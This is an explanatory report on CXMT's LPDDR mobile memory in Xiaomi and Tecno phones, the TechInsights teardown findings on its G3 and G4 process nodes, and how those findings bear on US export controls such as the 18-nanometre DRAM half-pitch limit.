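# CXMT memory in Xiaomi phones, the TechInsights teardown and the US response

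## Mobile memory, CXMT and the US export rules

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. In late November 2023 it announced the first Chinese-made LPDDR5, a recent type of phone memory, and named Xiaomi among the phone makers that had validated it. In January 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, published an analysis of an older type of CXMT memory from a Xiaomi phone. Chips like these interested US officials because US rules restrict what a Chinese factory may buy once the lines in its DRAM are fine enough, and because the memory beside AI processors is also a form of DRAM.

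### How phone memory works

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell of one transistor and one capacitor, which is charged for one value and empty for the other. To read a row of cells, the chip raises the voltage on a wire called the word line. This switches on the transistors in that row, and each capacitor shares its charge with another wire, the bit line, where an amplifier detects the tiny shift in voltage. Reading disturbs the charge, so the chip has to write the value back. The capacitors also leak, so the chip has to rewrite every row many times a second even if nothing reads it, which is why the memory is called dynamic random-access memory.

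Memory makers cut costs by shrinking cells to fit more bits on each silicon wafer. Each cell's capacitor must still hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect, so manufacturers have to build it taller and narrower as its footprint shrinks. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node. The relevant dimension under US law is the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring repeated lines in the memory array. At a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, the lines repeat every 36 nanometres.

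LPDDR is the low-power family of DRAM. According to *CXMT’s LPDDR5 Release Fuels in Chinese Memory Market* (2023), an article from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, the standards body JEDEC separates it from DDR, used mainly in servers and PCs, and from GDDR, used in image processing. New LPDDR generations mainly bring more speed. LPDDR4X transfers up to about 4.3 gigabits per second over each data pin, LPDDR5 up to 6.4 and LPDDR5X about 8.5, though SK Hynix and Micron had mobile parts running at 9.6 by late 2023. Newer generations also use less power per bit, partly because their signals need less voltage (0.6 volts in LPDDR4X, 0.5 in LPDDR5). They tend to have larger dies, the single pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine in a package. Eight 12-gigabit dies, for example, make a 12-gigabyte package. Phone makers do not all switch to a new generation at the same time. In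 2023, TrendForce still counted LPDDR4X as the mainstream and expected LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X together to pass 25% of the market that year.

An LPDDR standard specifies the pins, voltages, commands and timing of the connection between the memory and the phone's processor. It does not specify the process node, so the manufacturer chooses how small to make the memory cells. Micron has built LPDDR5X on two successive nodes, and a company can also move an older standard to a new node to get more dies from each wafer. An LPDDR4X chip may therefore come from a finer process than another firm's LPDDR5 chip. A phone's specification sheet lists the standard but not the half-pitch.

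Measuring the half-pitch requires a laboratory, and TechInsights specialises in this work. Its engineers open the package, read the markings on the die, and image and measure the circuit under a microscope. Its customers are mostly chip companies studying their competitors, patent lawyers looking for infringement, and investors. The firm also sells market forecasts and compliance advice. Its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026), for example, covers defence contractors and suppliers who need to know where hardware from blacklisted Chinese firms turns up. Most of the detailed work is available only to subscribers. The public page of TechInsights' *Narrative* on smartphone memory in the third quarter of 2024 gives two figures, a 57% rise in revenue over the year and Samsung's share of over 49%, after which readers must register. Much public discussion of a teardown is therefore based on a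 title, a short summary and whatever a newspaper has quoted.

### CXMT and the three firms ahead of it

Zhu Yiming founded CXMT in 2016 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. It was one of several Chinese memory ventures started that year. By the end of 2019 its first factory was processing 20,000 wafers a month and making DDR4 and LPDDR4 at 19 nanometres. The company is partly state-owned. Investors with links to the Hefei government hold 36.8%, and China's national chip fund is another large shareholder, although the prospectus for CXMT's 2026 share sale states that nobody controls the company. The shares began trading in Shanghai in July 2026.

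CXMT had less than 1% of the DRAM market in 2023, while the three leaders, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, together had more than 97%, according to a Nikkei Asia article carried by the market research firm Counterpoint Research. TrendForce, another market research firm, put their shares of revenue in the second quarter of that year at 39.6% for Samsung, 30.1% for SK Hynix and 25.8% for Micron. Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, and Micron is American.

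CXMT has grown quickly since. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows its share of DRAM revenue rising from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later. Its share was 9% in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung at 38%, SK Hynix at 29% and Micron at 21%, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. DRAM prices had soared by then. Total revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, to about $200 billion for the quarter, while the number of bits shipped grew by only about 4%. CXMT had reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the newest mobile standard, by August 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

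### The October 2022 limit on technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, set a threshold for Chinese DRAM factories on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) bars anyone from shipping an item under US export jurisdiction without a licence if they know it will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes DRAM at "18 nanometer half-pitch or less". Similar thresholds apply to logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres, or any non-planar transistor) and NAND flash storage (128 layers).

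The limit applies to individual factories. If a plant makes DRAM covered by the limit, any item under US jurisdiction needs a licence if it will be used for chipmaking there, whether it is a spare part or an etching machine. A plant that stays at 19 nanometres falls outside this particular provision, and one company can in principle own plants of both kinds. BIS allows no licence exceptions and reviews applications with a presumption of denial, but it decides case by case for Chinese plants whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. A companion provision bars American citizens and companies from servicing equipment in plants covered by the limit without a licence, even equipment that US export law would not otherwise reach.

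In US export law, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier cannot just ignore warning signs. For chipmaking equipment, materials and the related software and technology, the 2022 rule also requires a licence when the supplier does not know whether a Chinese plant makes chips advanced enough to be restricted. The supplier must still judge the plant, often relying on what the customer says. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these factory rules as the strictest part of the 2022 package but not necessarily the most effective. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters. Much of the equipment also works equally well for older and newer nodes, so an order may not show which kind of chip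 the plant will make.

The rule restricts what can be supplied to a factory. It does not forbid CXMT from making memory chips or Xiaomi from using them in phones. A teardown is relevant to the rule only indirectly, as evidence of what the factory that made the chip can do, and therefore of what the factory's suppliers should know. The 18-nanometre wording applied until December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) changed the definition for DRAM.

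### Listing a company

A technology limit applies to every factory that crosses it, regardless of owner, but someone has to determine which process node a factory uses. A listing names a company, so a supplier only has to check the name. It is less precise, though, because it can cut off the company's oldest production line along with its newest.

The Entity List is the main US export blacklist. The government may add an organisation when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Once a firm is listed, a supplier needs a licence whenever that firm is the buyer,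 intermediary, recipient or end user of items its entry covers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security most commonly applies a presumption of denial. Some entries cover everything under US export jurisdiction, but the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) note that others are narrower. Because the list restricts supplying a firm and not buying from it, a phone maker could keep buying memory from a listed DRAM company, though it might worry about whether that company could keep its machines running.

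The damage a listing does depends heavily on goods from outside the United States, since a memory factory also uses Dutch lithography machines and Japanese process tools. US export law ordinarily applies to a foreign product when its American content exceeds a threshold, in most cases 25% of its value. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also covers certain foreign goods made with US technology or software, or in a plant that relies on US equipment, even if they contain nothing American. In 2020 the US government used this reasoning to stop the Taiwanese company TSMC from making Huawei-designed chips. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $36 million settlement with the German company Bosch, which had sent Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software without the licences the rule required.

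Two chipmakers on the Entity List can face quite different restrictions, because BIS applies the strong versions of the rule only to entries that carry certain numbered footnotes. Footnote 4, which it created in October 2022, covered 28 Chinese organisations, many of them in supercomputing. Footnote 5 followed in December 2024 and is aimed at chip factories. CSIS explains that it can cover a foreign-made tool merely because the tool contains a chip made with US equipment, as practically every modern tool does. Tools exported from countries with equivalent controls are exempt, an arrangement designed with Japan and the Netherlands in mind.

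Congress requires the Defense Department to publish the Section 1260H list every year until the end of 2030. The list names "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and a company does not have to make weapons to qualify. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) justifies CXMT's listing in one sentence, which cites the company's affiliations with China's industry ministry and with the body that supervises central state-owned enterprises. That sentence does not mention nodes or products. CXMT has been on the list since January 2025 and is suing to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).

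This listing has limited legal effect by itself. Section 1260H requires only publication of the list, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, and the consequences come from other laws that refer to it. The main consequence is a ban on military procurement. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), the Pentagon may not contract directly with a listed company from 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 the ban extends to listed companies' goods that reach it through a contractor's supply chain. The ban does not cover other federal agencies or ordinary consumers. The President must also report to Congress every two years on whether listed companies belong on a separate Treasury list, which bars Americans from trading a company's securities. Such a bar would matter more to CXMT now that it has public shareholders.

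A 1260H listing does not itself require companies that sell chipmaking tools to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) notes that BIS treated names on a predecessor of the list as a warning sign and expected exporters to check whether the customer was a military end user. Exporters may well take the same care with CXMT, but they can continue to supply it. Placing CXMT on the Entity List would prevent that in most cases.

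### From phone memory to AI

Phone memory became part of AI policy because of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An AI processor sits idle for much of the time if data arrives too slowly, so designers place stacks of DRAM dies beside it and connect them with thousands of short wires. CSIS cites an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. HBM dies store bits in the same kind of cell as phone memory, and a manufacturer learns to make small, reliable cells by producing them in huge numbers for any customer. A company that gets good at making LPDDR5 phone memory has therefore gone some way towards making HBM. China depended on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for its supply and badly wanted a maker of its own.

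Making good DRAM is only part of making high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer also has to thin the dies, drill vertical connections through the silicon (through-silicon vias), stack the dies without ruining any of them and remove the heat. Someone then has to mount the stack next to the processor in an advanced package. A phone chip is not evidence that its maker can do any of this. BIS evidently regards these steps as a separate obstacle, because its December 2024 controls added equipment for making through-silicon vias. By Counterpoint's count, Samsung had 33% of DRAM revenue but 15% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025, while SK Hynix had 39% and 64% respectively. Samsung is the best-resourced DRAM maker in the world, so its lag in stacking suggests that making good DRAM is not enough. In the second quarter of 2026, CXMT held a tenth of the DRAM market and did not appear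 in Counterpoint's HBM table. By September 2026 it had started making HBM3E, a recent generation, in small trial volumes.

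## What CXMT announced and what the teardowns found

### The November 2023 launch

CXMT launched its LPDDR5 on 28 November 2023, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Launches First Domestic LPDDR5, Collaborating with Industry Partners for Market Expansion* (2023). Pan's South China Morning Post article, *China makes key progress in closing mobile memory chip gap*, dates the company's statement to Wednesday, which was the 29th. The new die held 12 gigabits and transferred 6,400 megabits per second over each data pin. Both figures were 50% higher than for LPDDR4X, which implies a comparison with an 8-gigabit die. Power consumption was 30% lower.

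CXMT offered the die in two packages. The larger stacks eight dies to give 12 gigabytes. It was the company's first package-on-package part, meaning it sits directly on top of the phone's processor. This saves space on the circuit board and keeps the wires between the two chips short. The smaller package holds 6 gigabytes, the capacity of four dies. Each die stores extra check bits, so it can find and repair some errors before the data leaves the chip.

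CXMT said that Xiaomi and Transsion had already validated the memory. Transsion is a Chinese company that sells phones mainly in Africa and South Asia, under brands such as Tecno. Pan links the claim specifically to the 12-gigabyte package, and both news reports attribute it to CXMT.

CXMT's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the draft prospectus for its share sale, describes how the company validates a chip. CXMT first tests a new chip in-house for reliability and compatibility. It then sends samples to customers, takes the chip through their certification and fixes any faults. After that, it decides whether to start mass production based on the state of the market and its customers. A phone maker's engineers have therefore approved a validated chip, but the phone maker may not have ordered any.

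By then Xiaomi had been using LPDDR5 for almost four years. On 6 February 2020 Micron announced that it had delivered the memory for the Xiaomi Mi 10, according to CDRInfo's *Micron Delivers First Mass-Produced, Low-Power DDR5 DRAM* (2020). Micron's *LPDDR5 media kit* lists packages of 6, 8 and 12 gigabytes and speeds of 5.5 and 6.4 gigabits per second. CXMT's chip matched the top speed and largest capacity of Micron's first LPDDR5, but Micron had since moved on to LPDDR5X. CXMT's chip offered Chinese phone makers a domestic supplier. Memory makers compete hardest on the share of working dies on each wafer and the cost of making them, and the published specifications include neither.

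### What a teardown can prove

The Mi 10 also shows how hard it can be to confirm such an announcement. Micron and Xiaomi had both announced that the phone would use Micron's LPDDR5, but when TechInsights took one apart that February, its 12 gigabytes of memory came from Samsung. Two other versions, with 8 gigabytes, also had Samsung memory, and TechInsights wrote that it was "still waiting to find the Micron LPDDR5".

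Phone makers commonly buy the same type of memory from several suppliers to get better prices and protect themselves against shortages, so two phones with the same name and specification can contain different chips. A teardown can prove that a supplier's memory is in one phone, but not finding it there proves very little about other phones of the same model. For example, finding Samsung memory in three Mi 10s was no evidence that Micron's announcement was false.

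A teardown starts with buying a phone and noting its exact model number and memory size. The engineers remove the circuit board and read the code printed on each package. The code on the Mi 10's memory, for example, is K3LK4K40BM-BGCN, which identifies the supplier and the product. This is enough for most components, but a supplier can leave the code off and a reseller can print a false one. TechInsights found no markings identifying the manufacturer on the memory packages in Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra. It identified the DRAM as Samsung LPDDR5X by matching it to a part it had first seen in Samsung's Galaxy S23+. Matching requires a library of known chips, so it helps less with a chip that nobody has opened before.

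An X-ray shows the metal inside a package, including the solder balls and the fine wires that connect the dies. An engineer can often count the dies from the arrangement of the wires, without opening the package. Silicon hardly shows up, so an X-ray is a poor way to tell one company's die from another's.

To identify the dies directly, the engineers have to destroy the package. They remove the plastic, usually with acid, and separate the dies. Manufacturers normally form a code in the die's metal during production, which makes it better evidence than printing on the package. The Mi 10's 12-gigabyte package contained eight 12-gigabit dies with the code K4L2E165Y8. CXMT announced a package with the same number and capacity of dies in November 2023.

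If a die carries no useful code, engineers can photograph it under a microscope, measure it and compare the layout of its memory blocks and control circuits with dies they already know. They can also cut through the die and examine the edge with an electron microscope to see its layers in profile. Grinding a sample at a shallow angle exposes the layers side by side, so that each is visible from above. TechInsights' *Micron Technology MT62F1536M64D8CL-026 1α 12Gb LPDDR5X DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, on a chip from a Realme phone, includes such images at the level of the word lines and bit lines. Engineers use the spacing of those lines to assign a die to a process generation. Even this most detailed step covers only the die being examined, so it cannot show how many the factory made, what share of them worked or how many phones received one.

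### The CXMT chips in a Redmi and a Tecno

Two public TechInsights summaries identify CXMT memory in named phones. *CXMT CXDBCCCDM-MA LPDDR4X DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers a part from the Redmi 12 5G, one of Xiaomi's cheaper phones. This summary is dated 15 January 2024 in a list of posts on the TechInsights website. *CXMT CXDB6CCDM-MA G3 8Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis*, which is undated, covers a part from the Tecno Spark 20.

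| | Redmi 12 5G | Tecno Spark 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CXMT part | CXDBCCCDM-MA | CXDB6CCDM-MA |
| Standard | LPDDR4X | LPDDR4X |
| Dies in the package | eight of 6 gigabits | eight of 8 gigabits |
| Capacity of those dies | 6 gigabytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Memory TechInsights lists for the phone | 4 gigabytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Package size | 14.99 × 10.01 × 0.68 mm | 15.0 × 10.0 × 0.78 mm |
| Process generation | G3 | G3 |

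TechInsights used feature size to assign the Redmi part to G3, the CXMT generation usually described as 18 nanometres. It measured the die in the Tecno part at 4.87 by 9.17 millimetres and found it "devoid of any salient markings", so the CXMT code that TechInsights gives for this part must come from the package.

The Redmi figures are inconsistent. Eight 6-gigabit dies make 48 gigabits, or 6 gigabytes, but TechInsights lists the phone with 4 gigabytes. Xiaomi sold the Redmi 12 5G with several amounts of memory, so someone most likely copied the phone's description from the 4-gigabyte version. The number or capacity of the dies could also be wrong. Neither mistake would change the main finding, because the part number identifies a CXMT product and TechInsights describes it as LPDDR4X throughout.

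CXMT kept developing LPDDR4X long after it launched LPDDR5. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCBM-MAA_die G4 16 Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026) describes an LPDDR4X die with twice the capacity of the Tecno die, made on the newer G4 process.

### The story of a late-2023 discovery

No public TechInsights page in English describes finding CXMT's LPDDR5 in a Xiaomi phone, although a common account says the company did so in late 2023. No established English-language news report names a Xiaomi phone from 2023 or 2024 in which anyone found the chip. A subscriber-only TechInsights report could still exist, and one of the many Chinese repair technicians and reviewers who open phones may have found the chip.

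TechInsights found LPDDR5 from suppliers other than CXMT in Xiaomi phones of that period. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Xiaomi Redmi Note 13 Pro 2312CRAD3C Smartphone* lists 12 gigabytes from Micron in that phone, which was released in September 2023. Its *Deep Dive Teardown of the Xiaomi Redmi K60 Ultra 23078RKD5C Smartphone* lists 24 gigabytes from SK Hynix. Xiaomi uses several suppliers, so neither result rules out CXMT memory in other units.

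The story may well have come from conflating two real events. CXMT named Xiaomi in its LPDDR5 launch, and seven weeks later TechInsights published its page on CXMT memory from a Xiaomi Redmi phone. The second customer is also consistent with this explanation, because Tecno belongs to Transsion. A reader who missed the difference between LPDDR4X and LPDDR5 could easily take the TechInsights page as confirmation of the launch. TechInsights also publicised a CXMT discovery in early 2025, in *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, but that was DDR5 from a Gloway memory kit for PCs.

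Four claims need separate evidence: CXMT announced the chip, Xiaomi validated it, a phone shipped with it, and a teardown confirmed it. The announcement is certain. The evidence for validation is CXMT's statement, which is plausible because Xiaomi could easily have contradicted it. CXMT's accounts provide some evidence of shipments. No public teardown confirms the chip's presence.

CXMT's *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, breaks down the company's DRAM revenue by product generation. The fifth generation consists of DDR5, LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X, and this numbering is unrelated to the G numbers of CXMT's manufacturing processes. These products had no revenue in 2022 and made up 0.42% of DRAM revenue in 2023, or about 36 million yuan ($5 million). CXMT dates mass production of DDR5 to 2024 and of LPDDR5X to 2025, so the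 2023 sales were probably LPDDR5, in amounts consistent with samples and perhaps a small first batch.

In 2024 the fifth generation's share rose to 15.65%, or about 3.6 billion yuan. The prospectus reports 3.17 billion yuan in revenue that year from the DDR family, including DDR4. Even if every DDR chip CXMT sold had been DDR5, 420 million yuan (roughly $58 million) of the fifth-generation revenue would still have come from low-power products. The true figure was higher because CXMT was still selling DDR4. CXMT therefore sold LPDDR5 in commercial quantities in 2024, and phones are its most obvious use.

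CXMT's accounts do not show who bought its LPDDR5. About 85% of the company's main sales in 2023 and 86% in 2024 went through distributors, and the prospectus identifies the largest customers only by letter. It states that LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X have entered the supply chains of Xiaomi and Transsion, but it groups the two products together and gives no date or phone model. The statement would therefore be true even if Xiaomi had started with LPDDR5X in 2025. Xiaomi may well have sold phones with CXMT's LPDDR5 in 2024, but no public source identifies one.

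*CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development*, Li's February 2025 article for the Taiwanese trade outlet DigiTimes, cites EE Times China for the claim that CXMT launched LPDDR5 in late 2024. This cannot be the date of the announcement, which two news organisations had covered a year earlier, and it does not fit well with the 2023 revenue. The source may have meant when CXMT began supplying large volumes, or the year may be a mistake.

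### LPDDR5X and the Xiaomi 18 Fold

CXMT presented its LPDDR5X range on 28 October 2025. TrendForce (2025) reports that versions running at 8,533 and 9,600 megabits per second had been in mass production since May, and that customers were testing a 10,667 version. The range included dies of 12 and 16 gigabits and packages of up to 24 gigabytes, twice the capacity of CXMT's largest LPDDR5 package from 2023. The chips are also compatible with LPDDR5, which makes them easier for a phone maker to adopt. Micron had introduced LPDDR5X in 2022, so CXMT was about three years behind, compared with nearly four years for LPDDR5.

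According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China’s CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025), Xiaomi planned to use this memory in its premium phones in 2025, and CXMT claimed about 30% of the Chinese smartphone market for its LPDDR products. Caixin labels the summary as for reference only, and it does not name a phone. The supply is credible because CXMT listed Xiaomi as a customer in its prospectus a month later, but the market share is less certain.

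The evidence for LPDDR6 is better. On 29 August 2026, CXMT and Xiaomi announced that CXMT would supply the memory for Xiaomi's folding phone, the 18 Fold (Reuters, *China’s CXMT to supply memory chip for Xiaomi’s upcoming folding phone*, 2026). Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, confirmed that the company's own Xring O3 processor would work with CXMT's chips, according to The Investor. Xiaomi was to receive the first batch, and CXMT called this the first commercial use of LPDDR6 anywhere (Li, *CXMT starts LPDDR6 mass production for Xiaomi 18 Fold, claiming global first*, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix had also developed LPDDR6, but neither had announced a phone that would use it.

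TechNode's *CXMT starts LPDDR6 mass production for Xiaomi’s upcoming 18 Fold* (2026) incorrectly dates the start of CXMT's LPDDR5 production to less than a year before this announcement. The date probably refers to the presentation of LPDDR5X in October 2025, which fits that timeframe, since even LPDDR5X production began too early, in May 2025.

CXMT was the first to get its memory into a phone, but that memory was not necessarily the fastest. Notebookcheck gives its speed as 10,667 megabits per second per pin with the Xring O3, with a maximum of about 12,800. According to TrendForce, SK Hynix was reportedly aiming for 14,400. Jin (2026), in *Исторический момент для китайской памяти*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports 60% more bandwidth than LPDDR5X and 20% lower power consumption.

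The 60% figure appears to be based on the maximum speed. An LPDDR6 channel has 24 data pins, compared with 16 for LPDDR5X, but reserves one bit in nine for error checking and other overhead. At 12,800 megabits per second per pin, a channel can carry about 34 gigabytes of data per second, 60% more than the 21 gigabytes of CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X. At the speed Notebookcheck gives for the Xring O3, the gain per channel would be about a third.

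Apple may be another customer. At an investor briefing on 7 September 2026, CXMT's general manager, Zhao Lun, responded to reports that Apple was validating its memory. He said the company was open to working with high-quality customers worldwide, but did not confirm an order. Wccftech expects Apple to buy only part of the memory for its Chinese phones from CXMT, because CXMT's factories have little spare capacity.

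Xiaomi scheduled the launch of the 18 Fold for the evening of 7 September, at a starting price of about $1,700, according to Internet Info Agency's *Xiaomi 18 Fold to Debut Globally with ChangXin LPDDR6 Memory* (2026). Jin wrote the next day that the CXMT memory was making its debut in the phone. News coverage from those weeks does not confirm that customers had received the phone, and no public teardown has surfaced. Xiaomi had also confirmed a supplier, Micron, for the Mi 10, which is a reason for some caution. Xiaomi is less likely to have substituted another company's memory this time, because no other memory maker had announced LPDDR6 for any phone.

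## Which node the chips were made on and whether it crossed the US limit

### From a die to a node

To find the half-pitch, an analyst photographs the exposed memory array with an electron microscope and looks for three repeating patterns: the word lines, the bit lines and the active areas, which are the strips of silicon that hold the transistors. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch. The analyst measures across many lines and divides by their number, which evens out the roughness of individual edges. TechInsights does more analysis on some chips. Its *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis* also identifies the materials and uses transmission electron microscopy, which images a very thin slice of the chip.

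The area of one cell is the word-line pitch multiplied by the bit-line pitch. For G4, the CXMT generation after G3, TechInsights published pitches of 29.8 nanometres for the active areas, 41.7 for the word lines and 47.9 for the bit lines, in a text that SemiWiki reposted. A G4 cell therefore covers 41.7 × 47.9, or about 2,000 square nanometres, or 0.0020 square micrometres (µm²).

Engineers also reduce the pitches to one number, the feature size F. In an idealised modern cell, the word lines repeat every 2F and the bit lines every 3F, so the cell covers 6F². *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's version of this cell to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Qimonda sank the word line into a trench beneath the bit line, which allowed a 6F² layout instead of the older 8F².

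TechInsights gives G4 a feature size (F) of 16.0 nanometres, a third of its bit-line pitch. At that size, the formula for an ideal cell gives an area of 0.00154 µm², but the real cell is 30% larger because CXMT spaced the word lines at 2.6F instead of 2F.

The same die can also fall well below or well above 18 nanometres depending on which lines are measured. According to Hertz (2021), in *Micron Unveils 1α DRAM Process Node*, the industry's node names refer to half the pitch of the active area, which for G4 would be 14.9 nanometres. Half the word-line pitch is about 21 nanometres, and half the bit-line pitch is about 24. A legal limit expressed as a single half-pitch is therefore open to dispute.

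### Labels and measurements

Once DRAM dimensions fell below 20 nanometres, manufacturers largely stopped giving exact figures and named their generations D1x, D1y and D1z, from coarser to finer. The next generations are D1a, D1b and D1c, which Micron writes with Greek letters. The names only show the order of each company's generations, so D1z cells from two companies may differ in size. TechInsights puts D1z at 15.8 to 16.2 nanometres for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and considers CXMT's G4 equivalent.

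The labels for CXMT's processes are less consistent. Experts quoted in the Korean press and relayed by TrendForce equate its D1x with 18 nanometres and its D1y with 17. TechInsights' *CXMT NA45B61GX8 D1x 22nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* applies D1x to a 22-nanometre die. CXMT's early DDR4 is usually called a 19-nanometre product. Li's DigiTimes article gives both 17 and 18 nanometres for the generation before G4. A Citigroup analysis reported by TechPowerUp gives 17 nanometres for the factory that makes CXMT's DDR5, the product in which TechInsights found 16.0. A figure like "17 nm" could be a company's name for its process or a bank's estimate, and it counts as a measurement only if someone states which lines they measured.

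### Half a nanometre

The 6F² formula shows how close the competing claims about G3 are. At 18 nanometres the ideal cell covers 6 × 18² square nanometres, or about 0.00194 µm². At 18.5 nanometres it covers about 0.00205 µm², and at 17 about 0.00173. Going from 18.5 to 18 shrinks the cell by only 5%, but it was enough to put a factory over the limit in the October 2022 rule.

In early 2024 CXMT reportedly told US authorities that its supposed 17-nanometre process was really more like 18.5, half a nanometre larger than the US restrictions cover. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules* cites DigiTimes for this claim. CXMT was planning to add 40,000 wafers a month at its Hefei plant and needed tools from suppliers including Applied Materials and KLA. TechPowerUp, also drawing on DigiTimes, wrote that CXMT had begun mass production of 18.5-nanometre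 chips at its new Hefei plant.

These accounts don't establish whether CXMT had renamed an existing process or deliberately made its cells slightly larger. Tom's Hardware writes only that CXMT "allegedly" notified the authorities, and mentions no American reply. The claim is plausible, since CXMT had an obvious reason to make it, but it is second-hand.

TechInsights' figure for G3 is 18.0 nanometres, which matches neither 17 nor 18.5 and is just on the restricted side of the limit. If F is a third of the bit-line pitch, as it appears to be for G4, the bit lines would repeat every 54.0 nanometres at F = 18.0 and every 55.5 at F = 18.5, so a 3% calibration error could make one look like the other. TechInsights has not published G3's pitches, so outsiders cannot check the figure, and CXMT could have argued for a different definition of half-pitch. The teardown makes it likely that G3 crossed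 the limit, but it does not settle the legal question.

No public source ties the LPDDR5 die that CXMT announced in November 2023 to G3. The Tom's Hardware article on the 18.5-nanometre claim mentions CXMT's LPDDR5 customers but not the process used to make the chip. G3 is the most likely process, because TechInsights did not see G4 on the market until January 2025 and believes that CXMT went straight from G3 to G4. However, the measured G3 phone dies are LPDDR4X, so their dimensions may not apply to the LPDDR5 die.

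### The conference paper of December 2023

Two weeks after the LPDDR5 launch, CXMT presented a different kind of memory cell at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a chip technology conference in San Francisco. Its transistor stands upright, and the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. This "gate-all-around" design lets the cell shrink to an area of 4F². At 18 nanometres, the cell covers 0.0013 µm², a third less than the ideal 6F² cell.

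Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules* quotes CXMT's summary of the results. The transistor passed more than a billion times as much current when on as when off. This matters in DRAM because the capacitor loses charge through the transistor when it is off. The transistor also needed only 62.5 millivolts of gate voltage to change the current tenfold, close to the theoretical minimum of about 60 millivolts at room temperature.

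The research firm SemiAnalysis saw the paper as an admission. Patel, Koch and Xie (2024), in *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, accused CXMT of violating the US controls on DRAM at an 18-nanometre half-pitch and on gate-all-around transistors. They argued that the rules did not exempt devices made for research and that CXMT had only one factory site, so American toolmakers could no longer supply it. They estimated that CXMT would spend $7 billion on DRAM equipment in 2024, $3.8 billion of it with American firms.

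The gate-all-around accusation looks wrong, because the rule's criterion for non-planar transistors applies to logic chips and CXMT had built a memory cell. The half-pitch accusation is more serious, because CXMT itself gave the figure of 18 nanometres and the rule restricted supplies to any factory producing such DRAM. Whether making a few experimental cells counts as producing DRAM chips is debatable. Suppliers would also have been mainly responsible for any breach, since the rule requires them to get the licences.

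CXMT had responded to such accusations in December, before the SemiAnalysis article appeared. According to Pan's *Tech war*, the company told the South China Morning Post that the paper described "fundamental research" into DRAM structure and the feasibility of a 4F² design, and had nothing to do with CXMT's current production processes. It called any accusation that it was violating export controls "completely inaccurate". The reply is credible for the phone chips, since CXMT's products use the ordinary 6F² cell. But it does not address SemiAnalysis's narrower point, which depends on where CXMT made the experimental device and whose machines it used. The paper is evidence of what CXMT's researchers could build, and has no bearing on which node was used to make the memory in a Redmi phone.

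### The 16-nanometre DDR5

The evidence for production below 18 nanometres came in January 2025, when TechInsights opened a Gloway memory kit for PCs and found sixteen CXMT DDR5 chips made on G4. Each die held 16 gigabits and measured 8.19 by 8.18 millimetres, or 66.99 square millimetres, for a bit density of 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. By TechInsights' way of measuring, G4 had a feature size of 16.0 nanometres, 2 nanometres below the 2022 limit, so a half-nanometre correction would still leave it below the limit.

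The G3 die from the Tecno phone holds 8 gigabits on 44.66 square millimetres, a density of 0.179 gigabits per square millimetre. G4's density is a third higher, but not all of the increase comes from the process. TechInsights found that G4's cell was 20% smaller than G3's, which by itself would raise the density by 25%.

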